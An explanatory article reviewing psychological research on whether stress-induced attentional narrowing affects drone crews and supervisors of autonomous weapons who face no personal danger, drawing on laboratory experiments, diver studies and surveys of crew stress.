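# Attentional narrowing in remote weapon operators who face no personal danger

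## What attentional narrowing is and why remote operators are a test of it

Attentional narrowing, popularly called tunnel vision, is a change in what people notice under stress. They keep using the information that matters most to their main task and use less of the rest. Psychologists call each piece of information a cue. A cue can be anything that could change a decision, such as a warning light, a child at the edge of a video image, or a doubt that a colleague has typed in a chat window. Much of the early field evidence came from people with good reason to be afraid, such as divers.

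The crew of an armed drone may sit several thousand kilometres from the aircraft, out of the enemy's reach, and someone who supervises autonomous weapons may work from a safe building. These operators may still fear killing the wrong person, failing soldiers who rely on them, or facing an inquiry afterwards. If threat causes narrowing, whether they should experience it depends on whether "threat" includes such fears. Because remote work removes bodily danger but leaves other stresses of combat, it can help test whether bodily danger is necessary for narrowing. Narrowing in safe operators would show that it is not, but an absence of narrowing would be less conclusive, because the remaining pressures might have been too weak to cause it.

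### The 1959 hypothesis

Most work on attentional narrowing goes back to Easterbrook's 1959 review article, *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior*. The article proposed a single process to explain why strong emotion sometimes improves performance and sometimes harms it.

In the usual account, emotion raises arousal, meaning bodily activation that shows in heart rate or sweating, and as arousal rises, people use a narrower range of cues. They first stop using peripheral cues, those only occasionally or partly relevant to the task, while they keep using the central ones. The effect on performance depends on the task. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* (Diamond, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) quotes the original article's conclusion: "There seems to be an optimal range of cue utilization for each task."

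As stress rises, the same narrowing of attention can first help an operator and then harm them. In an invented example, a drone's camera operator is following a lorry and using eight cues. Five bear on the decision to fire: the lorry's position, the aim of the camera, the road ahead, the people nearby and the messages in the chat window. The other three are irrelevant: a humming fan, a conversation behind the chair and a blinking light. Under mild stress, the operator stops noticing the three irrelevant cues and performs better. Under heavier stress, the operator also stops noticing the people nearby and the chat messages, but may still follow the lorry perfectly.

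Diamond and colleagues connect the hypothesis with an experiment on mice that Yerkes and Dodson published in 1908. Mice learned to tell black from white faster as the electric shock for a mistake got stronger, but they learned to tell black from grey best with a moderate shock. Many textbooks reduce these results to one curve for all tasks, on which performance rises with arousal and then falls. Diamond and colleagues object that performance on the easy task did not fall. People can still do a task that needs few cues under a great deal of stress. By the same reasoning, an operator may be able to keep a camera on a vehicle under stress that impairs their judgement of whether to fire at it.

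The usual account, in which general arousal narrows attention, is open to dispute. In *Threat but not arousal narrows attention*, Van Steenbergen, Band and Hommel (2011) point out that Easterbrook wrote of a drive to withdraw from something unpleasant, and that later readers replaced this with general arousal. The difference matters for people who are safe but excited, because their attention should narrow if arousal is enough, but may not if narrowing requires a drive to withdraw.

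### Telling narrowing from general decline

"Cue loss" is the neutral term for a failure to notice or use an available cue, whatever the cause. Attentional narrowing is one possible cause, but a stressed person can also miss a cue because of fatigue, a blurred picture or a message that scrolled away too fast.

Attentional narrowing reduces detection of peripheral cues more than detection of central ones. Suppose that calm operators detect 90 per cent of central cues and 80 per cent of peripheral ones. If stress lowers those figures to 89 and 55, their attention has narrowed. If it lowers them to 70 and 60, both have fallen by 20 points, which is a general decline like the one tiredness might cause. A researcher who measured only peripheral cues would see a large drop in both cases and could not tell narrowing from general decline.

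Even when a study includes both central and peripheral cues, comparing them can mislead. If the peripheral cues are also fainter or briefer, any drop in effort will affect them most and will look like narrowing. A good experiment avoids this by using instructions alone to make the same cue central for some participants and peripheral for others. Position on the screen doesn't reliably show which cues are peripheral, since a cue in the middle of the picture is peripheral if it does not serve the person's main task. A single accident is even harder to interpret, because it shows only what a crew missed on one day, and there is no calm version of that day to compare it with.

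### The Stroop measure

The Stroop task, a laboratory test from the 1930s, is a quick test for the loss of unimportant cues. A person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour, such as RED in blue ink, and has to name the ink colour. The word slows the answer. Stroop interference is the extra time taken compared with naming the colour of something that is not a colour word. The ink is the central cue and the word the peripheral one, although they occupy the same spot. If stress reduces attention to peripheral cues, the word should distract less and interference should shrink. Most experiments since the 1960s with external stressors, mainly loud noise, have found that it does. This seems odd at first, because most theories predict that stress worsens concentration.

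Booth (2018), in *Reduced Stroop Interference Under Stress*, tested 59 students in Istanbul, who wore headphones and pressed keys to report colours. One group expected very loud beeps at unpredictable moments and heard three of them, at 96 decibels. The other group heard the same three beeps at a comfortable 60 decibels. With quiet beeps, the students took an average of 700 milliseconds to report the colour of a row of symbols and 765 to report the colour of a mismatched word, so interference was 65 milliseconds. With loud beeps, the times were 714 and 736, and interference was 22. Stress made no reliable difference to overall speed, but it reduced how much the mismatched word slowed the students.

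This has two possible explanations. Stress may withdraw attention from less important cues, as in the 1959 hypothesis, or it may sharpen executive control, the part of attention that suppresses distractions in the service of a goal. The difference matters for anyone operating a weapon, because a person with better control could presumably let a useful peripheral cue back in, while a person using fewer cues might never know it was there.

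Booth looked for two signs of stronger control. People who have just suppressed the word RED are a little slower to report red ink on the next trial. Psychologists call this delay negative priming, and stronger suppression should lengthen it. Control should also increase after a trial on which word and ink conflict, so that the next conflict interferes less. Stress had no reliable effect on either measure, and Booth concluded that the stressed students were using fewer cues and were no better at controlling their attention.

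That reading is more likely, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that interference dropped. The negative-priming delay was longer in the stressed group (about 43 milliseconds against 23), as better control would predict. The difference was small enough to be chance, but the paper's Bayesian analysis gave only weak support (a factor of 2.8) to the view that stress had no effect on the delay. Neither group showed the tightening after a conflict, so that test could show little about the effect of stress.

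Booth also discusses contrary evidence from a 2016 experiment by Gur and Algom, which varied how often the word matched the ink color. When the two match often, people are normally more inclined to read the word, so it influences them more. Stress reduced interference but did not weaken this inclination, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that stressed people attend less to the word. Booth replies that Gur and Algom's measure combined the harm from a mismatched word with the help from a matching one, but admits that the reason for the conflict is unclear.

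Two other findings limit how far the Stroop result generalizes. People who report feeling anxious tend to show more interference, so the anxiety a person brings to an experiment can't be treated as equivalent to a stressor the experimenter applies. In *Threat of shock increases distractor susceptibility*, participants briefly held visual information in memory while expecting electric shocks, and the threat made distractors more disruptive, which is the opposite of what the 1959 hypothesis predicts in its simplest form. Narrowing may protect people from distraction when they respond to a target in plain view but not when they have to keep something in mind, and weapon operators do both.

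### Two jobs at a distance

A remote crew has a pilot, who flies the aircraft, and a sensor operator, who controls the camera and guides the weapons. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences*, a review by Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues of psychological stress among American crews, also includes a mission intelligence officer, who handles communication with analysts and other agencies. Most of the work is watching. A crew may follow one person for days or months, learning his routine and seeing his family, before anyone orders a strike, and afterward it keeps watching to count the dead and assess the damage. It also watches over friendly troops on the move. Live pictures and sound reach the ground station throughout, and a quiet shift can turn into an attack at short notice. The crew faces little or no physical risk, and many crews have driven home to their families at the end of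 a shift. During an attack, the central cues are those that keep the weapon on its target. Somebody walking into the picture, or an analyst's typed doubt about who the target is, can easily become peripheral.

A remote supervisor also works from a safe place but does less of the finding and aiming than a crew. The weapons select or engage targets with some autonomy, and the supervisor monitors what they do and approves or stops it. One person may have to watch several weapons, and so cannot study any single target as a crew would. A crew has a continuous picture and its own memory of the past hours, while a supervisor may have a map, a proposed target, a short piece of video and limited time to object. The proposal is likely to be the central cue. The peripheral cues are whatever suggests that the proposal is wrong, such as an old timestamp on the video or a second vehicle that the software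 has not marked. A supervisor who missed them would let a mistaken attack go ahead by doing nothing.

Drone pilots who work close to a front line, within range of enemy artillery and drones, are not remote in this sense because they are in personal danger while they fly. If they miss things under stress, fear for their own lives can explain it, so they cannot serve as the test case.

### Danger, belief, other threats and arousal

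Combat usually involves physical danger, the belief that one is in danger, a threat to something other than one's own body, and arousal. Accounts of stress often don't distinguish between these four factors. Remote work separates them, and each leads to a different expectation about the operator.

Physical danger is the actual chance of harm, whether or not the person knows of it. A danger that nobody has noticed seems unlikely to change what a person attends to, unless it affects the body directly, as cold or lack of oxygen can. If narrowing required physical danger, a remote operator would be no more prone to narrowing than an office worker.

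Belief in danger is the more plausible cause of attentional narrowing, and experiments have induced that belief in people who were perfectly safe. If so, a remote operator's attention would not narrow while he knew he was safe, but it would if he came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that the ground station was under attack.

Remote operators would still be prone to attentional narrowing if it can be caused by a threat to something else they value, such as their reputation, their career or another person's life. Lojowska, Lucchi and Mulckhuyse (2024), in *Threat-induced prosocial behavior*, gave 54 people a rapid visual task, each in the same room as an anonymous partner behind a partition. In some blocks of trials, slow or careless answers would bring the participant an electric shock. In others the shock would go to the partner, and in the rest nobody was at risk. Participants' pupils widened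 under either threat, and they turned to the target faster than in the safe blocks. Danger to the partner sped them up as much as danger to themselves. The blocks that threatened only the partner come close to a remote crew's position, since participants knew they were safe. However, the task had no secondary cue that participants could miss, so it shows that another person's danger affects attention but does not test narrowing. *When Threat Comes from Within* includes a threat that is not physical, the expected loss of points in a game, but it measures working memory. If threats of this kind do narrow attention, an operator's narrowing should vary with the stakes. It would be slight on a routine watch and worst when troops are under fire or a mistake would be hard to defend, and the stress that crews report on duty would then matter more than their distance from the fighting.

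The remaining possible cause is arousal without threat. Van Steenbergen and colleagues showed unpleasant, pleasant and neutral pictures to eleven students, who then had to look either towards or away from a cross that appeared suddenly to one side. Looking away takes longer because the eyes jump to anything new, and a smaller delay suggests that the cross captured less attention. The delay was about 75 milliseconds after neutral and pleasant pictures and 61 after unpleasant ones. Since unpleasant and pleasant pictures both widened the pupils, the researchers conclude that arousal alone is not enough to produce this effect. The evidence is weak, with only eleven participants and a pupil response to pleasant pictures that only just reached significance. The delay also shrank because students were slower to look towards the cross, whereas better focus should also have made them quicker to look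 away.

Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, disagree with the conclusion. They cite experiments from their own laboratory that raised alertness without emotional material, by varying when people could expect a display to appear. More alert participants gave the targets more weight and separated them better from distractors, but their visual short-term memory tended to hold less. On this view, arousal is enough to narrow attention, so an operator with nothing to fear could still narrow in the excitement of a chase that is going well. Sørensen and Barratt think threat has a second effect, which is to draw extra attention to the threatening object. A drone crew might then attend more to a man who seems to be carrying a rifle and less to the people standing next to him.

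## Whether narrowing needs real danger or only the belief in it

Divers in open water are in some danger and know it, so studying them cannot show whether the danger or the knowledge of it changes what they notice. Around 1970, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, working for the US Navy on ways to measure underwater work, separated the two by faking a dive.

### Novice divers and a false dive

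The group had started with real dives. In *Underwater Work Measurement Techniques* (1971), Weltman, Egstrom and colleagues describe how novice divers watched for a light at the edge of their vision at the surface, in a tank and in the ocean. Sometimes the divers also had a visual task in front of them that demanded attention. At the surface, this central task did not affect how well they watched for the light. Under water, some novices took much longer to respond to the light.

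The surface result shows that the central task did not by itself use up the attention needed to notice the light. The researchers suspected that the risk of diving slowed the responses under water, but a diver also breathes through a regulator, gets cold and has to work to stay in place, and any of these could slow a response. It is also unclear why only some of the novices slowed down. They may have been the frightened ones, but slowing in a subgroup is weaker evidence than slowing across the whole group.

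For their next experiment, on dry land, Weltman, Smith and Egstrom refurbished a broken altitude chamber to look like a high-pressure facility. Fifteen men went inside, believing the pressure would rise to that found 60 feet (18 metres) under water. Air hissed and the pressure gauges moved, but the pressure never changed. Fifteen others did the same tasks outside.

In the central task, each man worked at his own pace through a set of Landolt rings, circles with a small gap whose position he had to report. At the same time, he tried to detect flashes of light at the edge of a diving mask. The researchers recorded heart rates and measured anxiety with the Multiple Affect Adjective Checklist, a questionnaire about how a person feels at that moment.

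The two groups did equally well on the rings, but the men in the chamber detected significantly fewer of the lights and had significantly higher heart rates. Their questionnaire scores indicated "mild" anxiety, while the men outside had normal scores.

In this summary for the Navy, Weltman and colleagues give no figures for any of these differences, so the men in the chamber might have missed a few extra lights or most of them. But on an ordinary t-test at the 5 per cent level, two groups of fifteen differ significantly only if their averages are at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation apart. If the researchers used such a test, the loss of peripheral lights was substantial in this sample, although small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate it. The result for the rings is less secure, because with groups this small the researchers could easily have missed a moderate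 decline in the central task.

Even so, the pattern fits attentional narrowing, and cold, pressure and hard swimming cannot explain it. The faster pulse is also easier to interpret than a diver's. Weltman and colleagues warn that diving nearly always mixes physical effort with anxiety, and they consider a raised heart rate a likelier sign of anxiety when performance does not also improve. The men in the chamber performed no better than the men outside, who did the same work.

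The groups differed in their surroundings as well as their anxiety, however. The men inside were in a closed space with hissing air and moving gauges, which could have distracted them from the lights whether or not they were afraid. A third group of men who sat in the same chamber and heard the same hiss, but knew that the dive was a sham, would have helped separate the effects of fear and distraction. Without such a group, the experiment is better evidence that real danger is unnecessary than that belief in danger caused the loss.

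The Navy work also compared novice and experienced divers, which matters because drone crews are not novices. Pairs of divers bolted together a structure of pipes, pressurised it to test for leaks, and solved written problems before and after. Novices were slower and solved the problems less accurately in the ocean than in the tank, even at 20 feet in clear water. Experienced divers took about the same time in both places, but in the ocean they tended to hurry the steps that needed judgement, such as the pressurising, and did worse on the written problems. The task had no peripheral cue, so it did not test narrowing, but the results suggest that an experienced person's practical skills can hold up under stress while their deliberation suffers.

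### The threat of an electric shock

Later researchers mostly replaced elaborate deceptions with the threat of an electric shock. The possible harm is small and brief, but it is to the participant's own body, and the researcher can tell participants when a shock is possible and when it is not.

Hu, Bauer, Padmala and Pessoa used this method in 2012. In their first study, 19 people did the Stroop task, and the threat of shock reduced the interference from the word, as expected if threat narrows attention.

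Booth objects that the experiment included congruent trials, on which the word matches its ink color. Frequent matches make people readier to read the word, and stress might stop them from making that adjustment, which would look like reduced interference. Booth's own experiment with loud beeps had no congruent trials, and interference still shrank. Loss of the adjustment therefore cannot explain every such result, though it may have contributed to the one with shocks.

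A larger problem is that other experiments with shocks had conflicting results. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of this research, lists Stroop studies in which the threat of shock improved performance, worsened it or made no specific difference. In one of these studies, by Choi and colleagues, participants had to say whether a picture showed a house or a larger building while ignoring a word printed across it. They did worse under threat when the word and picture conflicted. The researchers thought that watching for the shock used up mental resources that people need to resolve a conflict. Hu's experiment, from the same research group, had the opposite result. Older results are also hard to classify. Booth cites a 1964 experiment by Tecce and Happ as evidence that stress reduces interference, while the review cites it as showing no specific effect. The review suggests that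 differences in procedure may explain the conflicting results, especially in studies that predate computerised testing.

*State Anxiety Impairs Proactive but Enhances Reactive Control* reports a larger experiment, with 61 participants. When word and ink conflicted, participants made fewer errors under threat of shock than when they were safe, a modest difference of about 0.39 standard deviations. Threat had no reliable effect when word and ink matched. The difference in threat's effect between the two kinds of trial was only just significant (p = 0.044).

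The paper attributes the result to anxiety improving reactive control, the ability to stop a habitual response just as it threatens to intrude. Narrowing would also explain the result. According to the paper, anxiety also impairs proactive control, the ability to keep a goal in mind before it is needed. An operator would need proactive control to remember, through a long watch, that a particular building must not be hit.

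Shock experiments add less to the argument about safety than the false dive does, because their participants expect a real, if trivial, harm, whereas the sham chamber removed the danger. They do suggest that even a minor bodily threat can change performance. The direction of the change seems to depend on the task, and Hu's study, with 19 participants, is too small to outweigh the contrary results.

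### Heat, noise and reward

If belief in danger were necessary for narrowing, people who feared nothing should never show it. Several older experiments suggest that they do.

Bursill (1958) had people follow a moving target while watching for signals off to the side, in comfortable conditions and in hot, humid air. Heat made them miss more of the peripheral signals, but only when the central task was demanding. The heat therefore seems to have mattered when the two tasks competed for attention. If it had merely dulled people's senses or made them drowsy, they should have missed more signals during the easy version as well.

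Heat also made the tracking worse, which complicates the case for narrowing, because pure narrowing should have left tracking steady. Other heat studies are just as mixed. Azer, McNall and Leung (1972) found that both tracking and responses to peripheral signals suffered, which could be a general decline. Bell (1978) found no effect on the main tracking task but worse performance on a second task of processing numbers. That is closer to narrowing, although the loss was not in peripheral vision.

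In experiments published in 1970, Hockey had people track a target while watching a row of lights that spread out to either side. In loud noise their tracking held up better than in quieter conditions, and they still detected the lights near the centre, but they missed more of those further out. The central lights also came on more often, and when Hockey made all the lights equally likely, noise no longer put the outer ones at a disadvantage. People in noise had apparently favoured the lights most likely to come on, wherever they were. For a drone crew, this would mean that unlikely cues are the ones at risk of being missed, even in the middle of the picture.

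Forster and Grierson tried to repeat Hockey's result in 1978 and did not find the effect. Booth's experiment with beeps is independent evidence that noise can reduce the use of a less important cue, but the beeps were unpleasant and unpredictable, and the students who heard them reported more stress by the end. Steady noise is therefore a purer case of narrowing without threat, but the evidence that it narrows attention is more contested.

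Reward can have a similar effect. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *Visual Search* (1973), the psychologist Herschel Leibowitz cites an experiment in which Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin offered people incentives for good tracking. Their tracking improved, but their detection of peripheral signals got worse, even though they had no reason to be afraid.

Leibowitz also reports an experiment of his own that found no narrowing under severe physical stress. Eight people spent eight hours a day in a room at 105 °F (41 °C), walking on a treadmill in 20-minute spells and losing as much as 5 per cent of their body weight in fluid. While walking, they responded to lights in front of them, which came on about six times a minute, and to lights at the side, which came on about every 40 seconds. More than 7,000 measurements showed no change in reaction time to either. Reaction times did not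 change even at the end of the day, when the researchers made the treadmill faster and steeper until each person's heart was beating as fast as it could, about 200 beats a minute in a young adult.

Men with mild anxiety in a sham chamber missed lights, while people close to physical collapse did not, which is awkward for the view that arousal alone narrows attention. Exertion and emotion may be different kinds of arousal, even though both speed up the heart. The exertion experiment may also have been too easy to show an effect. Responding to a light every ten seconds is undemanding, and Bursill found narrowing only under a heavy load. The final test also lasted just two or three minutes, which at the usual rate allowed about four side lights per person.

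Leibowitz himself attributed the result to practice, since the participants had rehearsed the task before the experiment began. A study by Abernethy, a student in his laboratory, gave him reason to think this mattered. Participants in that study looked for faint lights at the side while attending to a central one. Whenever they missed a light, Abernethy told them and showed it again, brighter. The lights had to be about 100 times brighter to be visible in the first session than in the fifth. Performance on the central task stayed the same throughout, so people had not improved at the edges by neglecting the centre.

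Practice may protect drone crews too, but the conditions for learning are worse. Abernethy's participants looked for one kind of signal and found out at once when they had missed it. A crew may not learn until long after a strike that somebody was standing behind a wall, and the next important cue may look different. Leibowitz also left open whether practice would help under strong emotion or a heavy workload, because he had not varied either very widely.

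### The argument from false danger

The men in the false dive were safe, but they believed they faced a diver's risks, and their attention narrowed. The experiment therefore does not show whether attention would also narrow in a drone crew who know they are safe. If belief in bodily danger is what narrows attention, such a crew should be unaffected, and nothing in the experiment contradicts that. Army researchers who staged emergencies for recruits used the same kind of deception, so their results have the same limit when they depend on fear for one's own life.

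Part of the argument can be rescued, because people who know that they are safe can still respond to the sights and sounds of danger, as they do when they flinch at a film. A remote crew watches an attack and may hear the voices of soldiers under fire. The 1971 experiment had no group of men who knew that the dive was a sham, which would have been the closest match to a drone crew. If such a group had missed lights too, the case for narrowing at a distance would be much stronger. The experiment in which van Steenbergen and colleagues showed students unpleasant pictures is a faint hint that narrowing can occur without a belief in danger, since nobody can have thought that a picture would hurt them.

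Heat and noise can affect people who do not feel threatened by them. If the findings that they narrow attention hold, someone who fears nothing can still suffer from narrowing. These findings do not show that a drone crew will suffer from it. Heat strains the body directly and noise acts through the ears, whereas the stress of deciding whether to kill someone depends on what the decision means to the person making it, so it may not narrow attention even if heat and noise do.

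Reward comes closer to a crew's situation, because crews have strong reasons to keep the camera on the target, just as Bahrick's participants had strong reasons to track well. Those participants neglected the edges, but they may have made a sensible choice to give up signals that earned them less. In Booth's account of the 1959 hypothesis, by contrast, narrowing under stress is an involuntary side effect of limited attention. If neglect is a choice, a commander can change it by giving the other cues more weight, but an operator whose attention has narrowed involuntarily may miss those cues despite clear orders to look for them.

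The remaining question is whether a non-bodily threat, such as the prospect of disgrace or of another person's death, can narrow attention in someone who knows that they are physically safe. The experiment by Lojowska and colleagues, in which a partner might receive the shock, used this kind of threat but had no secondary cue for participants to miss. *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) describes an experiment that stressed participants by having an audience judge them. It also placed the main task at the edge of vision, which helps distinguish narrowed attention from narrowed sight.

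## How much stress remote crews show on duty

The prospect of disgrace or of another person's death could narrow a safe operator's attention only if the operator feels stress about it while there is still something to notice. Acute stress, which occurs during the mission, can come early enough. Exhaustion, depression and nightmares are later distress, which cannot have changed what a crew noticed before it began. Most research on remote crews measures later distress, probably because handing out questionnaires is much easier than attaching sensors to people on a military mission.

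### A two-hour flight in Italy

*Stress Profile in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Crewmembers During 2 h Operating Mission* (Valenzano, Moscatelli and colleagues, 2018) reports measurements from twelve experienced men, six pilots and six sensor operators, in an Italian squadron that flies the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone. The men were told to sleep at least eight hours the night before, and they flew from ten in the morning until noon. They chewed a cotton swab before the flight, every 30 minutes during it, and 15 and 30 minutes afterwards, so that the researchers could measure amylase, an enzyme in saliva that increases within minutes when the body prepares for fight or flight. An armband recorded skin response, the change in the skin's electrical resistance as people sweat. Before and after the flight, the men also filled in a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80.

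The Italian men's average anxiety score rose from 27.3 to 31.7 after flying. The increase was statistically significant, but the score was still well below the suggested threshold for clinically significant symptoms, which Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) give as 39 or 40 in *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*. Their 41 Israeli drone operators averaged 33 on the same scale, slightly more than the Italians just after flying, although the Israelis' questionnaire was not tied to a particular flight.

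The bodily measures are harder to interpret. Amylase was lower early in the flight than before it, then peaked 15 minutes after the flight. Valenzano and colleagues suggest that tension before take-off raised the first reading and that landing raised the later ones. That may be right, but amylase also tends to rise over an ordinary day, and the study had no non-flying comparison group.

In one analysis, skin response was above its starting level from the first hour onwards. In a second analysis, which compared the two roles and applied a standard correction, the change over time was no longer significant. The second is more trustworthy because the first has degrees of freedom (roughly, the amount of independent information behind a test) of 10 and 60, whereas twelve people measured seven times should give 6 and 66. The change in amylase was significant in both analyses.

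The study's results do not support two of its other claims. The researchers write in the abstract that pilots reacted more strongly than sensor operators, but in the discussion they write the reverse. They found no reliable difference between the roles in anxiety or in how the bodily measures changed over time, so neither version is supported. They also report significant correlations between anxiety and skin response (0.21) and between anxiety and amylase (0.29). With twelve people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A correlation of 0.21 would be significant only in a sample of nearly 90.

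Valenzano and colleagues mention no weapon release, and they did not test attention. The flight they studied seems to have caused mild arousal in rested men on an ordinary morning, so it is a poor guide to arousal in the minute before a missile launch.

### What crews feel during a strike

The best evidence for that minute comes from the crews' own accounts. *The Distance Paradox*, by Peter Lee, draws on 90 interviews he carried out in the Royal Air Force's Reaper community between 2016 and 2018, and on his observation of two squadrons. Almost all the crew members described a surge of adrenaline and a racing heart before and during a strike. Lee once sat behind a sensor operator who was guiding a missile on to a man on a motorbike. The operator held his breath for the half-minute that the missile was in the air, then exclaimed, "My heart's beating out of my chest!"

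In these accounts, the stress comes early enough to affect what a crew notices. For most crew members, starting the process of getting permission to fire was enough to trigger it. Lee estimates that a crew may fire only once for every five or six times it starts that process, so most of these surges of stress end without a shot. One crew member told him that the strikes that did not happen were harder, because the tension had no release and the crew had to leave a dangerous person at large.

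In slides for a talk on the same research, Lee quotes a pilot who had killed people both from a conventional aircraft and from a Reaper. The pilot described a dry mouth, hairs rising on the back of the neck, tension and a sick feeling in the stomach, and was surprised that "the body's reactions are the same" in both. Because the same person had both experiences, differences in temperament cannot explain the similarity. However, this is one pilot's memory, and the conventional flights may not have been very dangerous either, in which case the two situations differed less than they seem to.

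For some crew members the surges weakened with time, and one very experienced man said that he was "absolutely cold" during a strike and that his heart rate barely changed. Wayne Chappelle, a psychologist at the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine, told Scientific American's *Drone Wars* in 2013 that he had not heard of anybody having an unemotional reaction to firing a weapon. Lee's interviews suggest that unemotional reactions exist but are rare. Crew members who have them would be useful to study because, if arousal narrows attention, they should miss fewer peripheral cues than their colleagues.

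The accounts are less helpful on what causes the arousal. Lee attributes it to the crews' knowledge that an imprecise shot may kill civilians or allied soldiers, and to the added pressure of many people watching the video live. Some of the arousal sounds more like excitement than fear. According to The Intercept (2021), some crew members whose experiences Wayne Phelps collected for a book described short bursts of adrenaline after successful shots in support of troops in combat. The distinction matters because it is disputed whether arousal without threat narrows attention at all.

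A pounding heart does not show that attention has narrowed, either. The people on Leibowitz's treadmill still responded to the lights at the side when their hearts were beating at their maximum rate. Lee's interviewees described their physical reactions, but they could hardly have described cues they missed, because people do not remember what they never noticed.

In a study published in 2018, Chappelle's group interviewed 74 Predator and Reaper crew members about their emotional reactions to strikes. Those who had seen civilian casualties were 1.9 times as likely to report negative reactions as those who had not, and the figure was almost the same for those who had seen unintended damage to things other than people. No other factor the group examined made a reliable difference, including the number of strikes, earlier combat deployments, the sharpness of the video and how familiar the target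 was. The result for familiarity is unexpected, because Lee and other writers attribute much of the strain to the crews' long acquaintance with the people they kill. But the study was small, and the plausible range for the effect of civilian casualties ran from 1.1 to 3.3, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of familiarity.

Crews usually see civilian casualties after the weapon has hit, so distress at the sight cannot have affected their attention during that strike. Dread of seeing it again might affect their attention during the next one.

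### Twelve-hour shifts

Crews are often exhausted as well as tense. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) surveyed 72 Reaper pilots and sensor operators before, during and after their missions. Their squadron was understaffed and had moved from 8-hour shifts to 12-hour shifts, five days in a row.

After a mission, 81 per cent of the American pilots' questionnaires and 67 per cent of the American sensor operators' showed moderate anxiety (a score of 40 to 59 on a scale from 20 to 80). The Italians' average after their flight would have counted as low. Both groups flew the same type of aircraft, but the Americans worked much longer, slept less and supported combat operations, so it is unclear which of these differences made them more anxious.

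On a separate question about stress, however, the share of crew members reporting high stress fell from 13–15 per cent before a mission to 8–10 per cent afterwards. This question may have picked up more of the crews' other burdens. In interviews, they mentioned paperwork, family duties and lack of sleep, as well as the fear of making a mistake on a mission. The two measures of strain are both reasonable, but they moved in opposite directions over the same shift, so relying on either alone could mislead.

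The crew members also rated their own performance through the shift, from -3 at their worst to 3 at their best. On the day shift the average was 1.86 after three hours, 0.97 after six and -1.06 after twelve. On the night shift it fell further, to -1.49. Some said they began to "fall off a cliff" after about six hours.

If a crew in its tenth hour overlooks a person near the target, the cause could be fatigue rather than attentional narrowing, unless the crew was still handling the central task as well as it had in its third hour. The two can also occur together. Crew members said that critical moments brought a rush of adrenaline that relieved their tiredness, so a strike might help a tired crew track the target but leave its attention to the rest of the scene no better, or worse.

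Before their missions, the crew members rated themselves as generally better at concentrating on a single task than at shifting between tasks, and Scheiman and colleagues write of a tendency to "hyper-focus". These ratings describe the crews' usual style of attention, so they cannot show whether it narrows under stress. The air force may also select or train people who concentrate in this way.

### Surveys of later distress

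Chappelle's group, which has carried out many of the American surveys of drone crews, questioned more than 800 crew members between 2009 and 2011. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, 46 per cent of Predator and Reaper pilots and 41 per cent of sensor operators reported high operational stress. The researchers linked stress and exhaustion more often to long, erratic schedules than to combat.

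Results from the Global Hawk, a drone that carries no weapons, support this. Scientific American reported clinical distress in 17 per cent of operators of the armed Predator and Reaper and 25 per cent of Global Hawk operators. Clinical distress here means depression, anxiety or other symptoms that interfere with work or family life. If killing were the main source of distress, the operators of armed drones should have been worse off. Chappelle also told the reporter that distress among drone pilots had fallen from about 28 per cent to 10 per cent after changes to help them deal with fatigue. That fits the same explanation, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how much of the fall the changes caused.

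Combat seems to matter more when researchers ask about moral injury, the lasting harm that can follow when people do or witness something that violates their moral beliefs. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, surveyed about 375 people who work with American military drones. Moral injury was about twice as strongly related to how often people had seen combat on screen as to the support they received from colleagues and leaders. It was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants or for which people felt responsible. Some of this is built into the method, because the moral-injury scale includes questions about exposure to moral transgressions. Still, the result agrees with the 2018 interviews about strikes. Crews seem to suffer moral distress from harm to civilians as well as exhaustion from long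 hours.

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is less common among drone crews than their reported stress might suggest. A 2014 survey by Chappelle's group found moderate to severe symptoms in 4.3 per cent of operators. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) compares this with 10 to 18 per cent of troops returning from deployment, and with less than 1 per cent of drone operators in military records. Norrholm and colleagues put recent American estimates at 4 to 6 per cent. The gap between surveys and records may exist partly because crew members fear that admitting to mental health problems will harm their careers. With this possibility in mind, Scheiman and colleagues interviewed crew members one at a time, hoping that they would speak more openly.

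The rate of PTSD also depends on how it is defined. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, argue that drone operators often fail to meet the diagnostic requirement of exposure to a threat, but Norrholm and colleagues point out that the current American diagnostic manual counts exposure through a screen if it is part of a person's job. Xue and colleagues also report that 8.2 per cent of American drone operators developed PTSD within two years. Norrholm and colleagues give the same percentage, over the same period, for operators who received any mental health diagnosis. Their account is more likely to be right, because 8.2 per cent would be unusually high for PTSD alone in this group.

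Outside the United States, the studies are small. Of the 41 Israeli operators whom Gal and colleagues surveyed in 2014, about a quarter scored high enough to count as anxious, but the average scores for anxiety and depression were below the clinical thresholds. Operators with wartime experience were not reliably more anxious than those without it, although only nine people were in the second group. Those who had served more than three years reported more depression and stress than newer colleagues. Gal and colleagues suggest that this could be burnout building up over a career. It could also be partly chance, because four of their roughly fifty comparisons were significant, and two or three would be expected to be significant by chance alone.

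*Occupational health, risk factors, and protection among unmanned aerial vehicle operator* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a questionnaire survey of 62 Chinese military operators at high altitude. Memory problems were the most common complaint, at 45 per cent, and 32 per cent reported anxiety. The researchers ranked unreasonable work schedules as the top risk, just ahead of lack of oxygen. Their risk categories include workload, chemicals and radiation but not combat or images of it, so the ranking does not add to the evidence that schedules matter more than combat. Thin air can also impair memory directly, so these operators are a poor guide to crews at sea level.

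### Drone pilots at the front

Ukrainian drone pilots near the front line do similar work while in danger. The enemy hunts them, according to The Guardian's *‘Drone operators are hunted. You feel it from your first day’* (2025), and their casualties are widely thought to be high. They could serve as a comparison group for remote crews, because if both groups describe the same kind of stress, it cannot depend on personal danger.

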